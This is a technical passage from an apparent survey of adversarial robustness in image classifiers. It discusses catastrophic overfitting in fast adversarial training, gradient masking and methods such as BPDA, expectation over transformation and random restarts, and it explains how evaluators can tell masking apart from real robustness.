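Random starts shorten the perturbation, which only moves the collapse in robust accuracy to a larger ε. On CIFAR-10, they raised the largest ε at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. At ε = 16/255, one-step training with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, well below the 30.65% from ten-step PGD training.

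The pattern was different on ImageNet, where even plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM training did not. This is the opposite of what the length explanation predicts, though it may be due to chance, because these runs took too much compute to repeat with other random seeds.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

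FGSM finds the highest loss in the box if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network comes to this by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the box. They average this cosine over images and points and call the result gradient alignment. It is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the gradients are unrelated. In the example with a and b, the gradient is (4, 1) at the original image and (0, 1) wherever a is 0.5, so the cosine is 0.24.

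On the ResNet-18, alignment was 0.85 before training and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. For a simple network with random weights, alignment is provably high at the start. This explains why one-step training works at first. FGSM is a good attack on an untrained network and stays good until training produces enough curvature.

A single filter can cause the curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this in a small network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small differences between neighbouring pixels. A little noise could therefore switch many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find a single responsible filter.

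Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x + \eta)\big)$$

where ℓ is the loss and η is a random point in the box. With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any ε up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Training for 200 epochs instead of 30 did not bring the collapse back. GradAlign narrowed the gap to ten-step PGD training but did not close it, and it made FGSM training about three times slower, because the penalty itself contains gradients that training must differentiate again.

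### Linear losses under many targets

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, had already made linearity a goal of training. They measure how far the loss departs from its linear approximation at the worst point in the box:

$$\gamma = \max_{\delta} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top} \nabla \ell(x) \right|$$

In the example, the linear approximation is 4a + b, the difference is 4a² and γ is 4. The loss can change by at most γ plus the change the gradient predicts, so keeping both small keeps the loss low throughout the box. The training method LLR penalises both. Like PGD training, it needs an inner search for the worst point, but the search can be short.

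CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 8/255 with one or two PGD steps had 0.0% robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, and γ, the loss's worst departure from linearity, was around 10. With four steps, accuracy was 45.91% and γ was about a hundredth as large. Sixteen steps raised accuracy only to 46.14%. Training that instead used two steps to find and penalise the worst departure from linearity gave 44.50%.

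Andriushchenko and Flammarion, however, trained a robust network at the same ε using PGD with two steps of ε/2, although their two-step training also collapsed at larger ε. The result for four steps also makes GradAlign look less efficient. GradAlign triples the computation of FGSM training, to about six gradients per update, while four-step PGD needs five. GradAlign is therefore more useful at large ε, where training with short PGD attacks stops working.

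LLR tries to make a network more linear near its training examples. Targeted attacks are most reliable on a linear network, where one run per wrong class always finds an adversarial example if one exists. Qin and colleagues compared four training methods on a WideResNet-40-8, including CURE, which also penalises curvature. Their untargeted attack used the margin loss.

| Training | Untargeted attack | MultiTargeted | Difference |
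|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% | 5.47 |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% | 1.12 |
| CURE | 47.69% | 45.51% | 2.18 |
| LLR | 54.95% | 52.81% | 2.14 |

Adversarial training ranked first under the untargeted attack and third under MultiTargeted. On a smaller network, Qin and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, adding steps and restarts and finally targets. Accuracy fell from 53.32% to 51.14% for LLR and from 54.43% to 48.79% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may also mask gradients to some degree. That may be true of the networks they trained themselves, but Mądry's published network lost only 1.4 points in the same comparison. TRADES lost less accuracy than LLR without an explicit curvature penalty, so a defence doesn't need one to keep its loss of accuracy small under many targets.

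On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. Qin and colleagues did not run the MultiTargeted attack on ImageNet because covering 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 processors. Targeting only a few of the highest-scoring classes, as Gowal and colleagues did, would have been a faster check. At ε = 16/255, LLR no longer had an advantage. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

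### Newer accounts of the collapse

Several later methods aim for the benefits of GradAlign or LLR with less computation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises departure from linearity at the FGSM image itself, which removes the inner search. Niu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) that aligning logits instead of gradients halves GradAlign's training time and works better. They also report that alignment is unnecessary if the developer adds noise to the training image before computing the attack.

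This last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise helps only by shortening the perturbation, since noise on the image does not shorten the step that follows. *SORA* (2026) describes another method that this idea does not explain well. It uses larger random starts without clipping, so its perturbations can be longer than FGSM's. Length probably matters, as the experiment with steps of 7/255 showed, but it cannot be the only factor.

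*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, as an early warning before the collapse, the attack step begins to lower the loss on a few training images when it should raise it. The example behaves this way with only slightly more curvature. If −6a² replaces −4a², the loss at (1, 1) is −1, below its value at the original image, but at a = 1/3 and b = 1 the loss is 1.67 and the classifier is still wrong. Adding a penalty on such images reportedly prevents the collapse with almost no extra computation.

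*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that by the time the network fails, it has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. The paper treats this forgetting as a mechanism behind the loss of robustness. However, comparing networks from before and after the loss, as the paper does, cannot establish whether the forgetting causes it or just accompanies it.

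*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training images that the network learns to react to. On this account, the FGSM perturbation becomes such a pattern. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network. This would explain why accuracy on FGSM images jumped to 86.7% just as accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

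## Which masked gradients do restarts get past?

A restart gives an attack a new starting point, but the new run still follows the network's gradients. If those gradients are zero or wrong throughout the box, further runs fail for the same reason as the first. Restarts help when the gradients lead to different peaks of the loss from different starting points, and only some of those peaks are high enough to change the label.

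Athalye and colleagues sorted masked gradients by their cause. They call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence necessarily masks them, rather than when a network learns to mask them in training. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

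### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because one step of the computation is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.69 all become 1111110000. As with rounded pixels, the gradient is zero at almost every starting point, so restarting PGD amounts to trying random images.

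The remedy is a differentiable stand-in. The attacker computes the network's output as usual, but replaces the awkward step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression, and the result is nearly the same image. The stand-in can then be a function that changes nothing. If g is the clean-up step and f the classifier, the attacker uses

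$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \;\text{ evaluated at }\; g(x)$$

Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and one pixel has the value 0.64. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 0.6. If the gradient is positive, a step of 0.02 moves the unrounded pixel to 0.66, which changes the classifier's input from 0.6 to 0.7.

The stand-in should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

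The attack that thermometer encoding's developers designed for it left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA left 1% at about half that ε. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Mądry's adversarially trained network, without the encoding, kept 47% in the same study.

### Random gradients

Some defences make random choices, such as which of the network's units to switch off, each time they classify an image. The attacker's gradient is then computed for one random draw, and the next draw may give a different gradient. Attackers address this by averaging the gradients from several draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation.

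Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages +1, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the right sign 63% of the time, the average of ten draws 85% of the time, and the average of 100 draws almost always. A restart would begin at a different point, where the gradients are just as noisy.

Athalye and colleagues used ten random draws per step to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units at random, to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers had considered it computationally impossible to attack the whole range of random choices, and their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Averaging over the choices reduced this to 0.0%.

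Restarts can also make a randomised defence look worse than it is. If a network misclassifies an image 10% of the time by chance, and the evaluator checks it once after each of 20 ineffective runs, there is an 88% chance that at least one check will show an error. Athalye and colleagues therefore repeated their count, treating an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0.0% for random resizing and below 10% for activation pruning.

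### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences pass the image through a long loop before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. With 50 rounds, a slope of 0.5 per round shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and a slope of 2 enlarges it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Restarts don't avoid this problem, because the loop is just as long from any other starting point.

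The attacker can instead reformulate the problem without the loop. Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, searches for the closest image to its input that a generator network can produce, and classifies that image. An attacker can search directly over the generator's inputs, because a perfect search loop would not change an image that the generator had produced. The gradient then passes only through the generator and the classifier.

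Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's images, which would reduce a perfect version of the defence to 0% accuracy. But the real loop is imprecise and altered these images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, so they defeated this defence only partly. For a network whose gradient vanishes because its predictions are too confident, the reformulation can be as simple as rescaling the logits or changing the loss.

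These remedies do not smooth a rough loss surface. If the gradient is correct but the surface has many low peaks, the attacker needs longer runs, larger steps or more starts. Even then, restarts can fail if almost every start leads in the same wrong direction, as on networks with imbalanced gradients.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

The best-documented case of a rough surface began with a search for cheaper and stronger alternatives to adversarial training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added one of three penalties to the training loss. Writing z(x) for the list of logits of image x, and λ for the weight of the penalty, they are, on average over a batch of training images:

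| Method | Penalty | Images it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | $\lambda \lVert z(x) - z(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2$ | an image and its adversarial version |
| Clean logit pairing | $\lambda \lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2$ | two random clean images |
| Logit squeezing | $\lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert$ | one clean image |

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to classify an altered photograph of a cat as a cat. Adversarial pairing adds a penalty that also trains it to treat the photograph as similar to the particular original it was made from. Clean pairing is less intuitive, since the two images usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control, to see what the penalty did without adversarial images, and were surprised by how well it worked. Its best results required Gaussian noise on the training images. Clean pairing and squeezing take little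 more computation than ordinary training, because neither needs an attack on each image.

On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues reported 96.4% robust accuracy for adversarial pairing, 93.2% for adversarial training and 86.4% for squeezing. On ImageNet, with attacks aimed at chosen wrong classes, adversarial pairing raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%. But their ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so a run could move a pixel by no more than 20/255, while the box was 32/255 wide.

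### How a penalty on logits could roughen the surface

Clean pairing encourages small logits. If two images from different classes have logits of (10, 0) and (0, 10), the squared distance between these is 200. With logits of (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is only 2, and the classifier still gets both images right. The cross-entropy of each image rises from almost zero to 0.31, but the drop in the pairing penalty outweighs this if λ is large enough.

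Smaller logits alone do not make a network more robust, since dividing every logit by ten changes no prediction. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest ε that changes the label by dividing the logit gap by the size of the gradient difference (here the sum of its absolute values), much as MALT estimates the distance to a class. Shrinking the gap therefore raises the estimate only if the gradient difference shrinks by a larger factor. They found that adversarial training shrinks both, but the gradient difference much more, and hoped that squeezing the logits would have the same effect on the gradients.

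Logit squeezing seemed to protect networks against PGD, but only when combined with noise during training. After 40 steps of PGD, an MNIST network trained with squeezing alone had 0% accuracy, one trained with noise alone had 11%, and one trained with both had 79%. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads the effect of the squeezing penalty from the training images to the points around them.

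However, this estimate uses gradients at the original image, so it gives a large ε whenever the logits are flat there, even if they change sharply elsewhere in the box. A network could satisfy the penalty in the same way without becoming robust.

Mosbach and colleagues show the roughness in plots of the loss along two random directions, where clean pairing and squeezing produce many local maxima on MNIST. They do not derive it from the penalties. One possible explanation is that flattening the general slope exposes small ripples. Suppose the loss along some direction is

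$$s\,\delta + 0.02\,\sin(10\,\delta)$$

Its slope is s + 0.2 cos(10δ). If s is 1, the slope never falls below 0.8 and an attack climbs without interruption. If training reduces s to 0.1 and leaves the ripple unchanged, the slope turns negative in every cycle, and each cycle has a peak where an attack taking small steps can get stuck.

The roughness may not appear on every network. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight images for one of their squeezed CIFAR-10 networks and found no such bumps. But a plot along two directions can easily miss bumps in a box with 3,072 dimensions.

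### Tuning and restarts on MNIST

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own MNIST networks with these penalties and measured the effects of better attack settings and more restarts separately. The default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, chose 200 steps of about 0.2, and then ran this attack from 10,000 random starts.

| Training | Default attack, one run | Tuned attack, one run | Tuned attack, 10,000 runs |
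|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Tuning the attack lowered the logit-squeezed network's accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points for clean pairing, but only 2.5 and 4.7 for adversarial training. Among images that survived one tuned run, the extra runs succeeded on about 87% for the squeezed network but only 5% for the adversarially trained one.

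Tuning PGD may provide some of the same benefit as restarting it. A step of 0.2 is a third of the width of the box, so a single run can jump over low peaks and visit many regions. But on the two penalised networks, PGD could still find adversarial examples from other starts for most of the images on which such a run had failed.

Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, but it was less effective than tuned PGD. One run of SPSA left the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy and the clean-pairing network with 44.8%, both well above the PGD figures.

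### What the final losses look like

To see why so many runs were necessary, Mosbach and colleagues plotted histograms of the final cross-entropy loss from all 10,000 runs on individual images for the clean-pairing network. A line in each histogram marks a loss of about 2.30, above which a ten-class network is certain to be wrong.

The histograms differ from image to image. On some images, only a good starting point leads to a high loss, unlike in Mądry and colleagues' test with 100,000 runs.

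Suppose 9,990 attack runs on an image end at a loss of 0.5, and ten find an adversarial example with a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.5025, which looks like that of a robust image, and an evaluator who makes 20 runs has only a 2% chance of finding an adversarial example.

### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

On the other data sets, Mosbach and colleagues set ε to 16/255. Their default attack took ten steps of 2/255, and their tuned attack took 400 steps of 4/255. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the attacks targeted a random wrong class. Kannan and colleagues had released one of the Tiny ImageNet networks with their code.

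| Data set and training | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
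| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10, tuning the attack accounted for 20.0 of the 25.3 points that squeezing lost. The attack used fewer restarts than on MNIST, and the smaller ε may also leave room for fewer peaks. The default attack was weak in any case, because its ten steps could not cross the box, and tuning halved the accuracy of even the adversarially trained network.

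On CIFAR-10, squeezing looked 11 points more robust than adversarial training under the default attack, but was 5 points less robust under the strongest one.

Shafahi and colleagues also saw accuracy fall more with extra steps than with extra restarts on their own squeezed CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 8/255. Nine runs instead of one lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. In a separate test with a margin-type loss, going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered it from 49.73% to 40.94%. They describe both changes as slight, although the second is almost nine points, and argue that the network does not mask its gradients. They did not report a test that combined long runs with many starts. They acknowledge that the network is less robust against strong attacks than an adversarially trained one.

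### More steps on ImageNet

Restarts were not necessary to overturn the most prominent claim for logit pairing. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested an ImageNet network released by the defence's developers. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own evaluation code significantly lowered accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

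Under an attack targeting a random wrong class at ε = 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, compared with the claimed 27.9%. It predicted the target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Around some images, the paired network's loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss was lower close to the image. Attacks on the paired network generally took more steps to converge, but at this ε they reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy. A longer run is the right remedy for slow convergence, because a restart discards the progress of the previous run.

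When Engstrom and colleagues contacted the developers, the developers acknowledged the result but said the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 27.9% and 0.6% therefore come from different networks. The architectures seem to differ too, since the 27.9% is for an Inception v3 and Engstrom and colleagues describe the one they tested as a residual network. Outsiders could not test the unreleased models, but a figure from attacks of at most ten steps is weak evidence of robustness for any network.

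Engstrom and colleagues also criticise the training method. Mądry's approach minimises the loss on the worst allowed image. Adversarial pairing also includes a loss on clean images, and it generates adversarial examples by targeting particular wrong classes, which does not necessarily produce the worst ones.

### What pairing adds to adversarial training

Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training on batches that are half clean and half adversarial. Mosbach and colleagues tested both this and training on adversarial images alone. The table shows accuracy after the strongest attack on each data set. For Tiny ImageNet, training used adversarial images aimed at the least likely class.

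| Data set and batches | Adversarial training | With adversarial pairing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half adversarial | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, all adversarial | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, half adversarial | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all adversarial | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half adversarial | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all adversarial | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped in all three tests with mixed batches, but made little difference or did harm when every training image was adversarial. Perhaps the penalty mostly makes up for the clean half of the batch by linking those images to their adversarial versions. On Tiny ImageNet, pairing brought a 0.2-point gain but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 41.2% to 37.0%.

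Pairing also did fairly well when the classification loss used only clean images and only the penalty used adversarial ones, with accuracy of 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10. The study's text reports an MNIST gain of 1.7 points over adversarial training, but the gain calculated from its figures is 0.7 to 0.9 points, or at most nine of the 1,000 test images.

Further tests on Tiny ImageNet gave mixed support for the suspicion about targeted training examples, though Mosbach and colleagues report that the tests confirm it. With half-adversarial batches, untargeted examples raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 17.9%, and adding pairing raised it to 20.1%, though accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.7% to 37.4%. With fully adversarial batches, accuracy under attack was lower with untargeted examples (12.5%) than with targeted ones (16.3%).

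Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gain means that pairing makes these networks more robust, or only that it distorts the loss surface in ways their strongest attack did not overcome.

### When restarts work but cost too much

On MNIST, 10,000 runs of 200 steps take up to two million gradient evaluations per image. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reports results on the same networks from a single run of at most 20,000 forward passes. Accuracy fell to 6.1% for clean pairing and 2.6% for squeezing, compared with 4.1% and 5.0% after the PGD restarts. Counting both forward and backward passes, PGD needed up to 200 times as many. Small bumps probably hinder Square Attack less because it changes a whole patch of the image at once.

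The advantage did not fully carry over to CIFAR-10, where one run of Square Attack left the squeezed network with 7.2% accuracy and 100 PGD runs left it with 1.7%.

A network can also have a surface that restarts get past only slowly although nobody designed it to resist gradient attacks. Mądry's MNIST network, which they trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, is an example when the attacker has a limit on the Euclidean length of the change instead. *Square Attack* gives these accuracies:

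| Maximum length | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a length of 2.5, each tenfold increase in the number of runs lowered accuracy by 15 to 18 points. If that rate held, PGD would need about 10,000 runs to match one run of Square Attack. An evaluator who stopped at 100 runs would have seen restarts lower the network's accuracy but still overestimated it by more than 33 points.

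## How can an evaluator tell masking from robustness?

A masked network and a robust one can have the same accuracy under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that masking can make an attack fail without reducing the number of adversarial examples. Evaluators therefore also look at how the attack behaves.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if a gradient attack is working properly:

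1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more knowledge should not hurt. Thermometer encoding showed this sign. Images computed on a different, adversarially trained network fooled it more often than its developers' white-box attack did.
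3. An unbounded attack fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could turn any image into a picture of something else.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. A search that follows a slope should beat one that guesses.
5. A larger ε does not raise the success rate. The larger box contains the smaller one, so every earlier adversarial example is still available.

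The fifth sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, which tested image classifiers for paper ballots. On one of them, a VGG-16, APGD's results did not change monotonically as ε increased. On two others, gradients had vanished because of overconfidence, and a modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masking.

### Four networks that passed every check

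Ma and colleagues ran the checks on the four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The "Transfer" attack uses PGD images computed on an undefended network. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The last column is for margin decomposition (MD), which splits the loss into its two terms.

| Defence | One step | PGD | Unbounded PGD | Transfer | SPSA | Random sampling | MD |
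|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 23.06% | 27.52% | 100% | 10.89% | 24.80% | 0% | 54.93% |
| Feature Scattering | 22.60% | 31.36% | 100% | 11.11% | 28.20% | 0% | 57.84% |
| Bilateral | 28.90% | 39.05% | 100% | 9.23% | 36.00% | 0% | 60.61% |
| Sense | 27.29% | 40.14% | 100% | 9.90% | 37.90% | 0% | 60.09% |

None of the four defences showed a warning sign of masking. PGD beat the one-step attack and both black-box attacks, and it always succeeded when the perturbation size was unlimited. Ma and colleagues also took 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, sampled 100,000 random points from the box around each, and found no adversarial examples. Yet PGD had missed at least a third of the images on which MD succeeded, and half of them on Adv-Interp.

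The checks failed because the comparison attacks share PGD's weakness or have worse ones. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss, so if the true slope leads the wrong way, a good estimate does too. Adversarially trained networks usually resist adversarial images computed on an undefended network. Random points in the box barely move the logits, so random sampling can expose only very severe failures. The unbounded attack can leave the region where the gradients point the wrong way. Ma and colleagues also checked for both the third and fifth signs with this single attack, at ε = 255/255, so their results do not show how quickly success rises just above 8/255.

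Researchers still rely on the second check. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that black-box and gradient-free attacks on its malware classifier succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, about as often as gradient attacks or less often, and concludes that this consistency "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Adv-Interp would have passed the same test, with 24.80% for SPSA and 27.52% for PGD. The paper also reports attacks adapted to the defence, which are better evidence than agreement between standard attacks.

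### What a flat restart curve shows

Developers often report that extra restarts hardly lower accuracy and conclude that their network does not mask its gradients. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes DAJAT, a form of adversarial training that uses both mildly and heavily altered copies of each image. The paper's tests include targeted and untargeted PGD attacks of 500 and 1,000 steps, with single and multiple random restarts.

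Suppose an attack fails on an image in all 1,000 random restarts. By the 3/N rule, probably fewer than about 0.3% of starting points lead this attack to an adversarial example. This makes one kind of masking unlikely, where the loss surface is rough and has many low peaks, but a reasonable share of starting points still lead to adversarial examples. On such a surface, accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds restarts, as it does for the MNIST networks trained with logit pairing.

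The 0.3% applies only to one loss, one way of choosing the target and one step schedule. If the gradients are zero or misleading almost everywhere in the box, as on Adv-Interp, the curve is as flat as a robust network's.

A flat curve of attack success against restarts cannot rule out masking, however many restarts are run. Suppose an evaluator considers a network equally likely to be masked or robust, and expects a flat curve from every robust network and half of masked ones. A flat curve then raises the probability of robustness from 50% to only 67%. Ten times as many restarts would hardly raise it further, because those masked networks would still have flat curves. Failed runs with another loss or target could raise it, because they might have succeeded on a masked network where the first attack could not.

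DAJAT's results show a mild version of the problem, with more steps instead of more restarts. Accuracy was 61.09% after 20 PGD steps, 60.80% after 100 and 60.74% after 500, so the attack seemed to have found nearly all the adversarial examples. AutoAttack, which varies the loss and the target, reduced accuracy to 57.05%. (The paper labels the network in the PGD test a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 88.64% matches the WideResNet-34-10 in the AutoAttack test.) A gap of almost four points is not unusual for an adversarially trained network and does not suggest serious masking, but an evaluator could not have predicted it from the PGD results alone.

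A drop in accuracy with more restarts is also ambiguous. It proves that the first runs missed adversarial examples, but it doesn't prove masking, because restarts lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST networks by several points and those networks remained fairly robust.

### When chance errors look like successful attacks

If a network makes random choices, restarts can also make it look less robust than it is, because each run gives it another chance to err on its own. Even a network that misclassifies a harmless image only 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of misclassifying it at least once in 100 tries.

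Whether such errors should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They don't indicate whether the box contains an image that the network usually gets wrong. But *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how a real attacker would benefit from them by submitting the same input repeatedly until the network errs. The paper calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The danger is greatest when attempts need few resources and carry little risk, and a single success is valuable.

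Lucas and colleagues recommend removing the randomness, which an evaluator can do by resetting the random seed before each prediction. They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Repeated tries don't help the attacker when the noise is fixed, but with fresh noise, accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, even when each prediction used 100 copies. Under PGD, the fixed-noise and fresh-noise versions were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more copies. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the vote rather than from unpredictability.

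The result was less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning step. However, the extra 21 points under random noise may only reflect a weaker attack, because the noise kept changing. Even 67% may overstate the robustness, because according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found that defences of this type pass incorrect gradients back through the diffusion model.

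Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add noise to a network's internal features instead of its input. Their classifier makes 100 noisy predictions for each image and returns the most frequent class. On CIFAR-10, it rejects the image and gives no answer if fewer than 33 of the 100 predictions agree. The classifier will eventually reject even a clean image by chance if it is run on that image often enough.

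To correct for this, Addepalli and colleagues draw one set of noise vectors and use it for every attack in a series. The classifier's output then depends only on the image. Without rejection, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 54.61% after one PGD run and 54.57% after ten. Averaging the gradient over up to 100 random draws did not strengthen the attack either, which suggests that the noise was not hiding useful gradients.

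An attack that uses a fixed set of noise vectors might succeed only against that set. An evaluator can check for this by choosing the worst image with one set and measuring the error rate on that image with another.

Addepalli and colleagues also take the nearly constant accuracy under restarts as a sign that their network does not mask gradients. This stability is good evidence against a rough loss surface, but an ensemble of six attacks with several loss functions reduced accuracy to 51.00%, about 3.6 points below the result from restarts alone.

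### Testing the attack on a network with a known answer

When an attack fails, an evaluator usually cannot tell whether there was anything to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) solves this by changing the network so that there always is. The test works as follows:

1. Keep the defended network but replace its final layer with a new one.
2. Train the new layer so that every test image has an image of a different class close to it.
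3. Run the original attack on this modified network.
4. Count how often the attack finds an adversarial example.

Any failure in the last step is due to a weakness in the attack. The paper reports that the test could have revealed weak evaluations of 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later broke.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The new layer produces new logits, so a problem in the original logits may disappear. For example, an attack that struggles with the imbalanced logits of Adv-Interp might do well on the modified network. The test is also designed mainly for networks whose final layer is linear.

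### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for problems in the record of the attack itself. They define six indicators, each with a remedy:

| What the indicator detects | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use a differentiable stand-in for the faulty part |
| The loss changes by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance of the image | Average the loss over random changes |
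| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
| The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| An attack without a limit fails | Change the loss |

The third problem is a common programming error. PGD returned the last image instead of the best one in the four most popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. On a defence that randomly transforms its input, the original attack had found adversarial examples for 33% of the images and then discarded them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still lists unverified implementations, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets among the main reasons for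 misleading robustness claims.

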